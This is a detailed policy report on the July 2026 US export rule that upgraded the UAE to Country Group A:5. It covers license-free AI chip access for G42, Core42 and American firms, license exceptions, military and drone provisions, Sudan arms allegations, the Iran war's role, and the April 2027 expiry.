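G42's entry does not appear to cover Khazna. BIS expressly extended the eight American companies' entries to their subsidiaries, but not the entries for G42 and Core42. Khazna could argue that G42's entry applies to Group 42 Holding, "including" G42 Cloud Technology, and that G42 Cloud Technology is just one example of the companies covered. Crowell & Moring's summary attached "and their subsidiaries" to all ten companies, but the text of the supplement does not support that for the two Emirati ones.

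A better argument would be that Khazna is not the ultimate consignee. Data center operators often act as landlords, providing a building, electricity and cooling while the tenant owns and controls the servers. If G42 or Microsoft rented space from Khazna and had its servers delivered there, the tenant might be the ultimate consignee. BIS wrote in a note under the table listing the two Emirati companies that a recipient may take delivery at any of its addresses in the UAE. But the note mentions only items shipped under STA, which neither company can use, so it gives chip exporters limited assurance. A landlord also doesn't fit the definition of an intermediate consignee very well, because it keeps the servers on its premises for years and doesn't deliver them to anyone.

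The outcome would probably depend on what the contract says about who owns the servers, who can open the racks, and whose name is on the shipping documents. Until BIS answers, a cautious seller would apply for a license or ask for Khazna to be added to the list.

**A private bank in Dubai buys servers to detect fraud.** The bank isn't listed, so the seller needs a license, as it did before July. The bank's size and reputation don't remove that requirement, though they could help when BIS reviews the application.

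The bank can instead rent computing power from Microsoft, Oracle or Core42 in the UAE, and on the reading of "end user" above, it would not need a license or a place on the list. It can also lend an approved company the money for chips, or act as an intermediate consignee. BIS has in effect steered private businesses in the UAE toward renting from a short list of suppliers.

### How another company can join the list

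Any company in the UAE, or any American company that operates there, can ask BIS to add it to Supplement No. 8. The company can request approval for chips, for STA or for both. BIS takes these requests through its existing advisory opinion procedure.

A company normally requests an advisory opinion to find out how BIS interprets the EAR, or whether a particular sale needs a license and is likely to get one. The opinion does not oblige BIS to issue that license. BIS accepts requests by mail, email or through its website. If the question concerns a particular user, the company must send all the information it has about the parties and what they plan to do with the goods. It should also give model numbers where appropriate, the classification if it knows it, and technical literature that lets BIS verify the classification.

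BIS added a faster and more political process to this procedure for Supplement No. 8. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days of receiving the request, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the company and, if the Secretary approves the request, to begin adding the company to the list.

A company approved within 35 days may wait longer to receive chips, because the exemption applies only to companies that are "listed" and BIS set no deadline for finishing the amendment. A company with a favorable letter from BIS should therefore wait for its entry to appear, unless BIS tells it otherwise. The rule has no provision for the secretary missing the 30-day deadline, and a lack of response does not count as approval.

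The first requests could have gone through this process by August 14, if companies filed them on the day the rule took effect. Twelve days later, the list still had no new names. BIS may have refused the early applicants, received none, or still been working on the amendments.

BIS said little about how the secretary should decide. In its discussion of STA, it promised to assess American national security and foreign policy interests case by case, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". It gave no separate criteria for chips, though it would presumably apply similar ones. Morgan Lewis expected BIS to look to the physical security, cybersecurity and anti-diversion measures that some UAE companies had developed to obtain earlier authorizations. If so, G42's arrangements may become the standard for its competitors.

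The rule states no role for the Defense Department in these decisions. The secretary can consult the Pentagon about a new chip recipient, and the national security adviser may well bring in its views, but the rule requires neither. This is surprising because BIS must involve the department in a much less important question under the same section of the regulations. When a manufacturer asks whether a component counts as "specially designed" for a controlled product, officials from Commerce, State and Defense all review the request and have to agree.

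### What BIS promised MGX

BIS said it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX, but it did not put the company on the list, so exporters must still apply for licenses.

BIS put this promise in the introduction to the rule, not in the regulations. Morgan Lewis concluded that it is not a "self-executing authorization". It also differs from the formal review policies in the EAR. Section 742.6, for instance, includes a policy of denying applications to send certain military items to China, and officials have to apply it until BIS amends the regulation. No such provision requires them to favor MGX, so BIS could turn down an application or abandon the promise without amending the EAR.

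The sentence is still valuable to MGX because BIS has publicly committed to a result and would be embarrassed to go back on it. The promise also has no expiry date, while the stronger approval held by G42 and Core42 lasts less than nine months unless BIS extends it.

The promise of favorable review may also help other companies if applications "involving" MGX include those for projects in which it has only invested. An unlisted data center operator could then cite MGX's stake to request favorable review, and BIS would have to decide how large a stake is required. MGX can still request an entry in Supplement No. 8, which would free its suppliers from having to apply for licenses.

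## What else can the UAE now import more easily?

The July rule also eased exports of drones, satellites, industrial equipment and some military goods to the UAE. BIS removed the country from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which opened or widened at least seven license exceptions for any recipient there that meets their conditions, and lifted restrictions on missile and drone projects. BIS also added the UAE to Country Group A:5, which made License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) available, but only for exports to UAE government agencies and the eight American companies BIS approved in Supplement No. 8.

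### Exceptions open to any recipient

In the Federal Register notice, BIS named seven exceptions that exporters to the UAE could not use, or could use only in part, while the country was in D:3 and D:4:

| License exception | What it covers | Limits for the UAE before July 10 |
|---|---|---|
| TMP (temporary exports) | Goods that leave the United States for a limited time or pass through it | Closed to chemical, biological and missile items sent for marketing or display, or in transit through the United States |
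| GOV (governments) | Shipments to US agencies, cooperating governments and some international inspectors | Generally unavailable for missile items |
| TSU (unrestricted technology and software) | Basic material such as operating instructions, sales information and bug fixes | Restricted for missile items |
| AVS (aircraft, vessels and spacecraft) | Craft on temporary visits, and equipment and spare parts for them | Restricted for missile items |
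| APR (additional permissive reexports) | Certain shipments from one foreign country to another | Generally unavailable for missile items |
| ACE (authorized cybersecurity exports) | Cybersecurity items, including intrusion software | Some provisions unavailable |
| BAG (baggage) | Belongings that travelers take with them | Some provisions unavailable |

The manufacturer in BIS's trade-show example can now take its drone to the fair under TMP, but has to bring it home afterwards. To sell one to a visitor, the manufacturer needs a license or has to qualify for STA.

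Exporters of missile items can still use only certain provisions of these exceptions, according to eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions*. The GOV provision they can use covers US government personnel and agencies, so the change helps suppliers of American forces in the UAE more than suppliers of Emirati forces. The same section suggests that an eighth exception, RPL, has also widened, although BIS did not name it in July. RPL covers repairs and replacement parts, and exporters to D:4 countries can use it for missile items only in narrow cases, such as spare parts for a manned aircraft.

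The change to ACE may be the most sensitive, and BIS said little about it. Squire Patton Boggs pointed out that exporters cannot use ACE to supply government users in any Group D country. The UAE is no longer in Group D, so its government bodies can now apparently receive intrusion software and network surveillance tools under the exception. ACE has other conditions, and § 740.2 rules out every exception for certain equipment mainly useful for secretly intercepting communications, unless it is for the US government. Still, a security agency could use intrusion software against dissidents as well as criminals, and BIS would not review a sale under ACE beforehand.

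### Missile and drone projects

When the UAE left D:4, BIS lifted the restriction on goods meant for long-range rockets and drones, and a similar one on help from American citizens, residents and companies. Until July, an American engineer could need a license to help an Emirati company develop such a drone, even if the drone had no American parts.

Neither change depends on Supplement No. 8. EDGE, Abu Dhabi's state-owned arms group, cannot use STA because BIS left state-owned corporations out of its approval for government agencies. But EDGE's suppliers and American consultants no longer face these two restrictions when the group builds drones.

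The rule leaves some restrictions on drones in place, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that the rule would "eliminate restrictions on support for the UAE's unmanned aerial vehicle programs". BIS kept a worldwide restriction on missiles and drones meant to deliver chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Exporters still need a license or an exception for parts that are on the Commerce Control List for missile reasons. An American who helps to design or repair a drone on the State Department's munitions list needs that department's approval.

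### What STA covers in practice

STA covers goods that the United States controls for national security, regional stability and several other reasons. In July, BIS highlighted military items, commercial satellites and spacecraft, and equipment for chip packaging, oil and gas production, desalination and civil nuclear power. It also mentioned thermal cameras that American companies could install for security at their data centers.

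Few businesses that would want the industrial equipment can receive it under STA. ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi national oil company, produces most of the UAE's oil, and ENEC, another state-owned company, is responsible for the country's nuclear power plant. Neither is a government agency, and neither was on the list that CustomsMobile checked in late August. Exporters therefore still need a license to send controlled drilling equipment to ADNOC, unless another exception applies. This part of the rule could become much more useful if BIS approves the large state-owned firms.

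The same problem affects space companies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that BIS had not publicly approved any Emirati commercial space company. An American manufacturer may be able to use STA to supply a satellite to the UAE's space agency, but not to Space42, a satellite operator in Abu Dhabi. Some spacecraft also need a separate decision from BIS before they qualify.

STA is available for drones that cannot carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. A drone that flies 1,000 kilometers with a small camera could therefore qualify if it could not carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers.

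Military goods under Commerce's control mostly have codes in what BIS calls the "600 series". They include many parts for military vehicles, ships and aircraft, as well as some complete ones. eCFR's *§ 740.20 License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* sets several limits on them:

- The final user generally has to be the armed forces, police or a similar agency of an A:5 government, or the US government.
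- The purchaser, the consignees and the end user must all have appeared on an earlier US license or similar approval.
- A complete military aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel qualifies only after BIS has approved that item for STA, in a review that includes the Defense and State departments.
- Missile-controlled items in the 600 series do not qualify.

Exporters can use almost no license exceptions for 600-series goods under a contract that includes a large amount of "major defense equipment", a category of especially significant military items. For the UAE, joining A:5 in July raised the threshold for this restriction from $14 million of such equipment to $25 million.

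A:5 membership also seems to help manufacturers in other countries. The UAE's armed forces now count as eligible final users, so a German company could apparently use American parts received under STA in a vehicle for the UAE army.

Exporters cannot use STA for most firearms, encryption items, chemical weapons items, or some dangerous pathogens and toxins. They can use it for many thermal cameras, but not for the infrared detectors inside them when sold separately, or for the technology to make either. STA also does not replace a State Department license. Greenberg Traurig stressed that the department controls many space goods, and the July rule did not change its requirements.

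### The conditions for using STA

Before shipping, an exporter must give the consignee each item's classification code and get a signed statement from the consignee. In the statement, the consignee agrees not to send the goods to a prohibited user or country and to hand over its export records if the US government asks. The exporter must then notify the consignee in writing that each shipment is under STA and keep a record of which statement covers it.

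A consignee receiving spacecraft items, or a private consignee receiving military goods, also consents in the statement to inspections by US officials. Consignees cannot use the main provisions of APR to send STA goods on to another country.

The UAE's Ministry of Defense, probably the recipient that stands to gain most, does not have to make these written promises, because government consignees in A:5 countries are exempt from signing the statement. The ministry still has to follow the EAR, and American officials can still ask to see the goods. BIS's *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* (2014), a set of answers for exporters, describes such checks as routine. But BIS has less paperwork to rely on if something goes missing, and it has no license application through which to ask questions beforehand.

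BIS can suspend any license exception without notice, stop a shipment at any stage, or order a ship to unload at its next port.

### How the UAE differs from other A:5 members

Country Group A has a column for each of the four multilateral export control regimes. In the Bureau of Industry and Security table, most A:5 members have marks in all or most of those columns, but the UAE's only Group A mark is in A:5.

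| Country | Regimes it belongs to | Marks in Group A | Who can receive goods under STA |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | All four | A:1 to A:5 | Any recipient that meets the conditions |
| India | Three | A:1, A:2, A:3 and A:5 | Any recipient that meets the conditions |
| UAE | None | A:5 | Only recipients that BIS has approved for STA |
| Israel | None | A:6 | Any recipient that meets the conditions, for less sensitive goods only |

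India is the closest precedent, because the United States named both countries Major Defense Partners before admitting them to A:5. India received that status in June 2016. According to the Federal Register (2018), India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime the same month, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. BIS moved it from A:6 to A:5 in August 2018, making it the 37th member.

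India also got more from its admission than the UAE did. BIS did not limit STA to a list of approved Indian recipients, and it removed one category of national security license requirement for India, so exporters of the affected goods no longer needed a license or an exception on that ground. The UAE rule removed no license requirement from the Commerce Country Chart.

Israel, Taiwan and Singapore are in A:6, which ranks below A:5 because exporters can ship only less sensitive goods there under STA. The UAE ranks above Israel, but most Emirati companies have less access to STA than Israeli ones. A company in the UAE must be listed to receive anything under STA, while an ordinary Israeli company can receive the less sensitive goods.

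This makes it hard to fully accept the claim that the UAE has joined America's "most trusted" partners. *US eases export controls on UAE* (Ata, 2026), published in Gulf News, used the phrase and reported similar words from Saeed Al Hajeri, an Emirati minister of state. Al Hajeri also correctly called the UAE the first Arab country to reach A:5. Its neighbors Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia are all still in D:3 and D:4.

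The phrase is fairly accurate for the UAE's government, whose agencies can use STA on much the same terms as other A:5 governments, but not for the country's companies, even state-owned ones, because each must get approval first.

The UAE could also lose its status. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its November rule on remote access to chips that Commerce would consider downgrading countries that tolerate evasion of the new restrictions.

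### About one license application a week

BIS estimates that the rule will lead to 50 fewer license applications a year, or roughly one a week, which suggests a modest change in the trade in goods other than AI chips. BIS did not explain how it reached that estimate or publish the total number of applications for the UAE, so the share of applications that will no longer be needed cannot be calculated.

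The exporters concerned gain speed and certainty, because they can ship without waiting for a decision that might go against them. They may not save time on paperwork. BIS estimated that using an exception takes an hour and a half on average, so fifty shipments under exceptions would take 75 hours, three times what it expected exporters to save on applications. BIS acknowledged that the burden from exceptions would rise but gave no figure.

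The law firm Crowell & Moring nevertheless called the UAE's move to A:5 one of the most significant expansions of export licensing flexibility for a Middle Eastern partner in recent years. This is compatible with BIS's estimate, because no other Arab country has comparable access. The number could grow if BIS approves companies such as ADNOC for STA.

### Reviews of Emirati investment in the United States

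The rule may also let some Emirati investors buy into American companies without notifying the US government. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Investors must notify it of certain deals involving American companies that make "critical technology" if exporting that technology to the investor would require a license.

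CFIUS normally ignores license exceptions when it applies this test, but according to Morgan Lewis it considers three, including STA. An investor that could receive all the relevant technology under STA may therefore not have to file on this ground.

Egan and colleagues wrote that companies added to Supplement No. 8 would have fewer mandatory CFIUS filings. That can be true only of companies with approval for STA, which G42 and Core42 lack. Morgan Lewis concluded that, for now, only the UAE government itself appears to benefit. Abu Dhabi makes many of its large foreign investments through companies such as Mubadala and MGX, which the exclusion of state-owned corporations probably leaves out. Even an eligible government investor might have to file under a separate requirement for some large stakes bought by investors with close ties to a foreign government. CFIUS can also review deals that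 don't require a filing.

### The accusation that the UAE armed Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

One objection to easing military and drone exports is that the UAE may pass weapons to others. Sudan's government, among others, accuses it of arming the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that went to war with the Sudanese army in April 2023. In January 2025, the US government determined that members of the RSF and allied militias had committed genocide, and imposed sanctions on seven RSF-owned companies in the UAE.

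The UAE denies supplying weapons to either side. It has said that its flights to Amdjarass, a town in Chad near the Sudanese border, carried humanitarian aid and supported a field hospital. A panel of experts that reports to the UN Security Council examined those flights and in early 2024 called the accusations of military support credible. Amnesty International later identified Emirati-made armored vehicles in Sudan. It also found Chinese guided bombs there and concluded that the UAE had almost certainly re-exported them.

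Sudan took the UAE to the International Court of Justice in 2025, accusing it of complicity in genocide. The court dismissed the case that May for lack of jurisdiction, because the UAE had not accepted the clause of the Genocide Convention that lets one country sue another. The judges did not decide whether the UAE had armed the RSF. Several independent investigations have produced substantial evidence that it did, but no court has tested that evidence.

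The July rule does not permit anyone to send American weapons to the RSF. Sudan is in D:5, the group for countries under a US arms embargo, and military goods shipped under STA generally have to end up with the forces of an A:5 government or the United States. The best-known cases in Sudan involve Chinese and Emirati equipment, so they do not show that the UAE diverted goods it received from the United States.

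The accusation is more damaging to BIS's reasons for trusting the UAE. BIS justified the upgrade partly by the country's "commitment to implementing effective export controls", and did not discuss Sudan in the notice. If the UAE secretly re-exported bombs to a war zone, that is evidence against such a commitment, even though the bombs were Chinese. The rule also leaves fewer chances to catch a problem early. BIS could previously question or refuse a license for drones bound for the UAE's armed forces, but under STA the exporter decides whether the sale qualifies.

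Some members of Congress wanted to restrict American arms sales to the UAE instead. In 2025, Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Sara Jacobs proposed barring them until the UAE stopped supplying the RSF.

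## Why did Washington do it, and what part did the Iran war play?

The Iran war probably helped the UAE win better treatment in July 2026, but it does not explain the whole rule. Washington had agreed in principle to supply the country with AI chips nine months before the war began, and it has not given a similar upgrade to the other Gulf states that helped defend American forces. The war better explains the military provisions. It may also explain why Washington dropped the license requirement for favored buyers instead of issuing more licenses.

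### The reasons BIS gave

BIS gave security reasons first in its Federal Register account of the rule. It wrote that the United States and the UAE had worked together for decades against Iran and the armed groups Iran supports, including Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis. It then cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its "key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American name for the campaign against Iran, but didn't describe that role.

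President Biden named the UAE a Major Defense Partner on September 23, 2024, when Sheikh Mohamed visited the White House. Only India had held the designation before. It signals close military cooperation but does not oblige either country to defend the other. According to BIS, the two governments also reached an agreement that month to help their forces operate together and to increase defense trade.

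The UAE stayed in D:3 and D:4 for almost 22 months after its designation as a Major Defense Partner. That wait was not unusual, since India was admitted to A:5 26 months after its own designation. But India joined three of the four multilateral export control regimes during its wait, and the UAE joined none. India's case therefore shows that a Major Defense Partner could reach A:5 without a war, but not that the UAE would have done so on its record in 2026.

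BIS also cited business ties, calling the UAE the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and valuing Emirati "foreign direct investment" in the United States at over $1 trillion. That seems too high for direct investment, which economists normally define as stakes of at least 10% in a business. Direct investment in the United States from all countries totals between $5 trillion and $6 trillion, so the UAE would have to own nearly a fifth of it. The figure more likely includes the shares, bonds and other assets that Emirati state funds hold. It is separate from the $1.4 trillion in future investment that the UAE pledged in 2025.

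The rule also created revenue opportunities for American companies, particularly in technology, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026). *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia had joined the UAE in pressing Washington to loosen chip restrictions for friendly countries.

The last official reason was the UAE's own export controls. BIS called the country a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods and noted that BIS keeps an export control officer there. It also acknowledged that smuggling networks might try to exploit the UAE's new status and excellent transport links. BIS had cited the UAE's role as a "critical global commercial and logistics hub" as a reason for the upgrade, but that role is also a reason to worry about diversion.

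Squire Patton Boggs cautioned clients that these reasons were BIS's own account of why it had acted. The agency did not say which mattered most.

### Operation Epic Fury and the attacks on the UAE

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026. They killed Iran's supreme leader and attacked its missile forces, navy, air defenses and arms factories. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, the military's Middle East headquarters, later told the Senate that the campaign lasted 38 days. American and Israeli forces flew more than 10,200 sorties and carried out over 13,500 strikes in that time, according to *U.S. Admiral Says Operation EPIC FURY Rolled Back '40 Years'*.

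Iran retaliated against Israel, American bases and the Arab states of the Gulf, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the region's oil exports. The first missiles reached the UAE within hours. Iran aimed many of them at Al Dhafra Air Base near Abu Dhabi, where American forces are stationed. Later attacks hit or dropped debris on Dubai's airport, the country's largest oil refinery, the port of Fujairah and several data centers.

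By May 10, the UAE's defense ministry had counted 551 ballistic missiles, 2,265 drones and 29 cruise missiles. Emirati authorities said 15 people had died, including two servicemen whose helicopter crashed after a malfunction, and more than 200 had been injured.

The UAE took an unusually large share of the Iranian fire. Cooper testified that American and partner forces across the region had intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post. On April 4, a few days before the ceasefire, the Emirati count was 2,141 drones and 498 ballistic missiles, about a third of each regional total, though the two militaries may count interceptions differently.

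The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on April 7, Washington time. By mid-May, the administration had told Congress that hostilities had "terminated", according to CBS News (2026), although the two sides had exchanged fire the week before. The ceasefire collapsed on July 8, two days before the UAE rule took effect. BIS must have been working on the rule before then, so the renewed fighting cannot be why BIS wrote it, though it may have affected when BIS released it.

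### What the UAE did in the war

American and Emirati officials have publicly confirmed the UAE's defensive role. Cooper told senators in May that five Gulf partners had "defended themselves, and they defended Americans", according to the War Department's *Centcom Commander Says Epic Fury Crippled Iran, Enhanced Military Partnerships*. He said American air defense crews had worked alongside partner countries' crews for the first time.

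The evidence for an offensive role is weaker. On May 11, the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the UAE had secretly bombed Iran. The UAE reportedly hit targets including an oil refinery on Lavan Island, in early April, at about the time President Trump was announcing the ceasefire. The New Arab's *UAE attacked Iran last month* summarized the Journal's account, including the claim that Washington had quietly welcomed the strikes.

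The UAE did not confirm the report, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Aaj News' *UAE carried out military strikes on Iran* (2026). H.A. Hellyer of the Royal United Services Institute, a defense think tank in London, said that Abu Dhabi had not confirmed what it had targeted, "or even if they have targeted" anything (RUSI's *The U.A.E. Has Been Secretly Carrying Out Attacks on Iran* (2026)). The UAE did acknowledge sending Mirage fighters to intercept Iranian drones that day. Independent researchers identified Mirages and Chinese-made Wing Loong drones, both of which the UAE flies, over Iran. This evidence makes the strikes likely but does not establish how many there were.

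| What the UAE did | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Shot down Iranian missiles and drones | Public statements by the UAE and US Central Command |
| Hosted American forces | Openly acknowledged, and a reason for Iran's attacks |
| Bombed targets in Iran | Anonymous sources and some visual evidence, without Emirati confirmation |
| Helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz | Wall Street Journal reporting |
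| Served as the launch point for an American attack on Kharg Island in March | An accusation by Iran |

BIS's phrase "key role" could refer to any of these. It is not official support for the report of airstrikes, because the UAE's air defenses and bases alone would justify it.

### Was the rule a reward?

In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it was upgrading the UAE "in recognition of" its defense partnership and its support for American security interests, "including Operation Epic Fury". The government so accepts that the UAE's wartime help was part of the reason for the new status.

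The Wall Street Journal went further and linked the chips to the UAE's help in the war. It reported on July 15 that the UAE had gained access to "coveted" AI chips after carrying out dozens of airstrikes, intercepting hundreds of missiles and keeping oil moving through Hormuz, according to a summary carried by Libnanews (2026). Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years but approached the White House directly after the war began. They pointed to India as a country that had won trade benefits after becoming a Major Defense Partner, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, which retold the Journal's reporting.

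If that account is right, the UAE saw the war as an opportunity and asked for roughly what it got. That is good evidence of what the UAE wanted and when it asked, but weaker evidence of why Washington agreed.

Other countries also helped and did not get the same treatment. Cooper named Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia alongside the UAE as exceptional partners, and all four are still in D:3 and D:4. Saudi Arabia reportedly bombed Iran too (Il Post's *I paesi arabi del Golfo non si sono solo difesi*, 2026), as did Bahrain and Kuwait, though not until July (The Jerusalem Post's *Bahrain, Kuwait secretly sent fighter jets to strike Iran this month*). Israel fought the war from the first day and remains in A:6, a less favorable group than the UAE's.

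Wartime help was therefore not enough to get a country into A:5. It could still have mattered a great deal for the UAE, which absorbed more Iranian fire than its neighbors and may have flown more missions over Iran. But the UAE already differed from the others before the war. It was the only Arab Major Defense Partner, had a detailed AI agreement with Washington, and had pledged an enormous sum in investment.

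In November 2025, three months before the war, the Commerce Department authorized the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the same number of chips on similar terms. By July 2026, G42 no longer needed a license, but Humain still did. The UAE's larger part in the war is an obvious possible explanation for the difference, but so are its years of lobbying and its relationship with the people around Trump.

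Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) suggested that officials likely wanted to get American and Emirati AI investments moving again and to reward "a close and vocal supporter" in the war. It added that the Trump family's financial ties to Sheikh Tahnoon may have helped.

### The chips were promised before the war

The May 2025 agreement is the main argument against the view that the UAE earned its chips by fighting Iran. BIS also discussed the chips separately from the war. In its press release, it linked the UAE's new Country Group to the defense partnership and the war, then introduced the chips with "in addition" and justified them as "consistent with" the 2025 framework. It also cited the framework when it described the chips in the Federal Register.

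Officials may have chosen that wording because pointing to an older agreement helped them avoid the appearance of trading AI chips for airstrikes. But the agreement was real, and Washington had begun to act on it with the licenses of November 2025, when the region was not at war.

The agreement did not get many chips to Abu Dhabi quickly. Some American officials were reluctant to sell directly to G42 because they feared China would gain access, according to Middle East Eye's *US officials do not want to sell advanced AI chips*. Just Security wrote that disputes inside the administration were still holding up exports at the start of summer 2026, and that before the rule G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

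The war had already been going on for months, so Emirati help had not been enough to end the disputes at once. But the rule did eventually bypass them, and it gave the UAE more than it was known to have secured in 2025. Public accounts of the 2025 deal described quantities of chips and conditions for getting them, but not an end to licensing for G42, which the rule grants without a limit on quantity. The war may have given the White House a reason to overrule cautious officials and be more generous than it had planned.

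By March, officials had begun to connect the Iran war with the AI partnership. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Combs that the partnership's work was "even more meaningful" in light of current events, and praised the UAE's courage. Emirati officials were due in Washington that week to discuss it. The UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, had just written to American businesses that the $1.4 trillion investment plan would stay on track despite the war and that the UAE intended to speed it up.

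### The war is a better explanation for the military provisions

The 2025 agreement concerned AI and semiconductors, so it does not explain why BIS also made it easier to export drones, military parts and satellites to the UAE. BIS wrote that these exports would leave the Emirati armed forces better equipped to support American interests in the region. The UAE had just used up large stocks of equipment defending itself and American troops, so it needed spare parts and faster deliveries.

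However, Washington rearmed the UAE mainly by means other than this rule. The State Department controls exports of the interceptors the country needed most. During the war, the administration approved about $7 billion in weapons for the UAE that it did not have to announce, including about $5.6 billion in Patriot missiles, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Middle East Online. Officials said they wanted to deter Iran without drawing the UAE deeper into offensive operations. That aim is hard to reconcile with the idea that Washington was rewarding the UAE for airstrikes, although different officials may have had different aims.

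The Major Defense Partner designation could also have led to the military provisions in peacetime, as it did for India. The war probably made them more urgent and easier to defend politically. By July 2026, BIS could justify grouping a country outside all four regimes with NATO members by pointing to American soldiers whom Emirati air defenses had protected, an argument it would not have had in January.

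### Would the Gulf buy Chinese chips instead?

The administration also had a strategic argument for selling chips to the UAE that predates the war. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued in 2025 that Gulf states would buy Chinese technology if the United States refused to sell them its own. On this view, every country that builds its data centers with American chips strengthens the American position, because its programmers learn Nvidia's software, its companies build products that depend on it, and switching to a Chinese supplier becomes expensive. Refusing to sell would instead give the Chinese company Huawei revenue and a large foreign customer to learn from.

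In March 2026, Combs reported, Sacks called the decision to let the UAE buy powerful chips a turning point in making American technology the "dominant standard". Sacks also used the war to dismiss fears about China, saying that Iran would not be bombing the UAE's data centers if they were "serving China". This argument is poor because Iran had reason to attack American-run facilities in a country that hosted American forces, whoever else might have been renting computing power there.

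The broader case depends on whether China could have supplied the chips. In June 2025, Under Secretary Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to Chinese companies. The draft UAE deal was for 500,000 chips a year, and each Nvidia chip was more powerful than Huawei's. Huawei could not have filled that order in 2025 even if it had stopped selling in China. Kessler's estimate is now a year and a half old, and China has been working hard to expand production, so it is likely to become a more credible alternative supplier.

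The UAE's behavior also suggests that it was not close to switching. G42 removed its Huawei equipment to win American partners while it still needed a license for every advanced American chip. In March 2026, during the war and with those licenses still required, the Emirati company Aleria finalized a major agreement for systems using Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, according to The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026). If anything, two and a half years of restrictions had given Washington leverage over the UAE's dealings with China.

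Supporters of the rule could reply that the UAE was patient because it expected the chips to come, and that an open-ended delay might have led it to stop waiting. Not every customer needs the best hardware, either. Just Security observed that most new AI deals in the Gulf seem to involve applying existing technology, such as tools for banks and factories, rather than training the most advanced models. Chinese chips are a more realistic substitute for that kind of applied work.

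Gulf investors also have alternatives besides China. Just Security pointed out that MGX had recently increased its investment in a data center near Paris built around the French AI company Mistral, and that the Saudi oil company Aramco had invested in a French quantum computing firm. It saw both investments as signs that Gulf investors want options outside the American and Chinese systems. If so, easier access to Nvidia's chips may not secure the exclusive loyalty Sacks hoped for.

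The argument also doesn't justify the whole July rule. It is a reason to sell American chips to the UAE, but Washington could have done that by issuing licenses promptly and keeping their quantity limits and security conditions. To justify removing the licenses, officials would have to show that the UAE would have turned to China because of the licensing paperwork, which BIS did not try to do in the notice.

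### Would chips and AI capacity leave the United States?

Critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that the rule lets too much American technology go. Advanced chips have been scarce for years, so sending them to the UAE leaves fewer for American companies. Computing power is also a strategic asset, because it determines who can train and run the most capable AI models. Just Security argued that the administration had "handed away" control over that asset and received little in return, with no new security commitments from the UAE and no visible concessions on its ties to China or Russia.

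Just Security estimated that the 35,000 chips authorized in November would fill a 100-megawatt data center. At that ratio, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus would hold about 350,000 chips of that generation, and the full 5 gigawatts would hold about 1.75 million.

BIS addressed the concern only with a phrase in the rule's summary, which said license-free access would come "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout". Nothing in the amended regulations puts this into effect. They do not give American customers priority when chips are short or allow an exporter's license-free shipments to be stopped because a US buyer is still waiting. BIS published no estimate of how many chips it expected to go to the UAE.

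More concretely, BIS wrote in the press release that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to make "matching investments" in US AI infrastructure. BIS gave no amount or deadline, and the regulations do not make anyone's access to chips depend on the investments. The promise still has some force, because BIS could refuse to extend G42's approval if the UAE did not invest.

Whether matching investments would solve the problem depends on what is holding back American data centers. If money is the obstacle, Emirati investment helps directly and could give the United States more capacity than it would otherwise have had. If chips are the obstacle, a matching data center adds to the competition for them. If electricity is the obstacle, chips sent to Abu Dhabi might otherwise have gone unused, and the UAE has cheap energy. But the UAE could build only slightly faster even before the war. In a model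 that Just Security cited, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States.

American companies would also control much of the capacity. The draft deal of May 2025 reserved four fifths of the chips for them, and eight of them can now import chips without a license. Microsoft, for example, decides who may use a data center it owns in Abu Dhabi. But the July rule does not preserve the four-fifths split, so G42 can buy a larger share if it has the money and Nvidia has the chips.

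Even under American ownership, a site in Abu Dhabi carries risks that one in Texas doesn't. The UAE controls the land and the power supply, and Iranian missiles can reach the site. The US government can forbid the resale of chips there and withhold future shipments, but it can't easily take back chips that have already arrived. A country that hosts a large part of America's computing power is also harder to pressure, and Just Security expected the rule to increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy.

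The administration has since shown that it worries more about who uses American chips abroad than about how many go there. Its November rule on remote access restricts Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers, but the Bureau of Industry and Security put no general limit on the capacity American companies can build overseas.

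## What happens to G42 and Core42 in April 2027?

G42 and Core42 will lose their license-free access to AI chips on April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts first. Suppliers would then need a license to send new chips to either firm, as they did before July 2026. Both firms could keep the chips they already have, and the eight American companies could keep importing chips.

Unless BIS issues a further notice, the authorization for G42 and Core42 "shall automatically expire on April 6, 2027", 270 days after the rule took effect on July 10, 2026. BIS set this limit in the Federal Register, in a note under the two companies' entries in Supplement No. 8.

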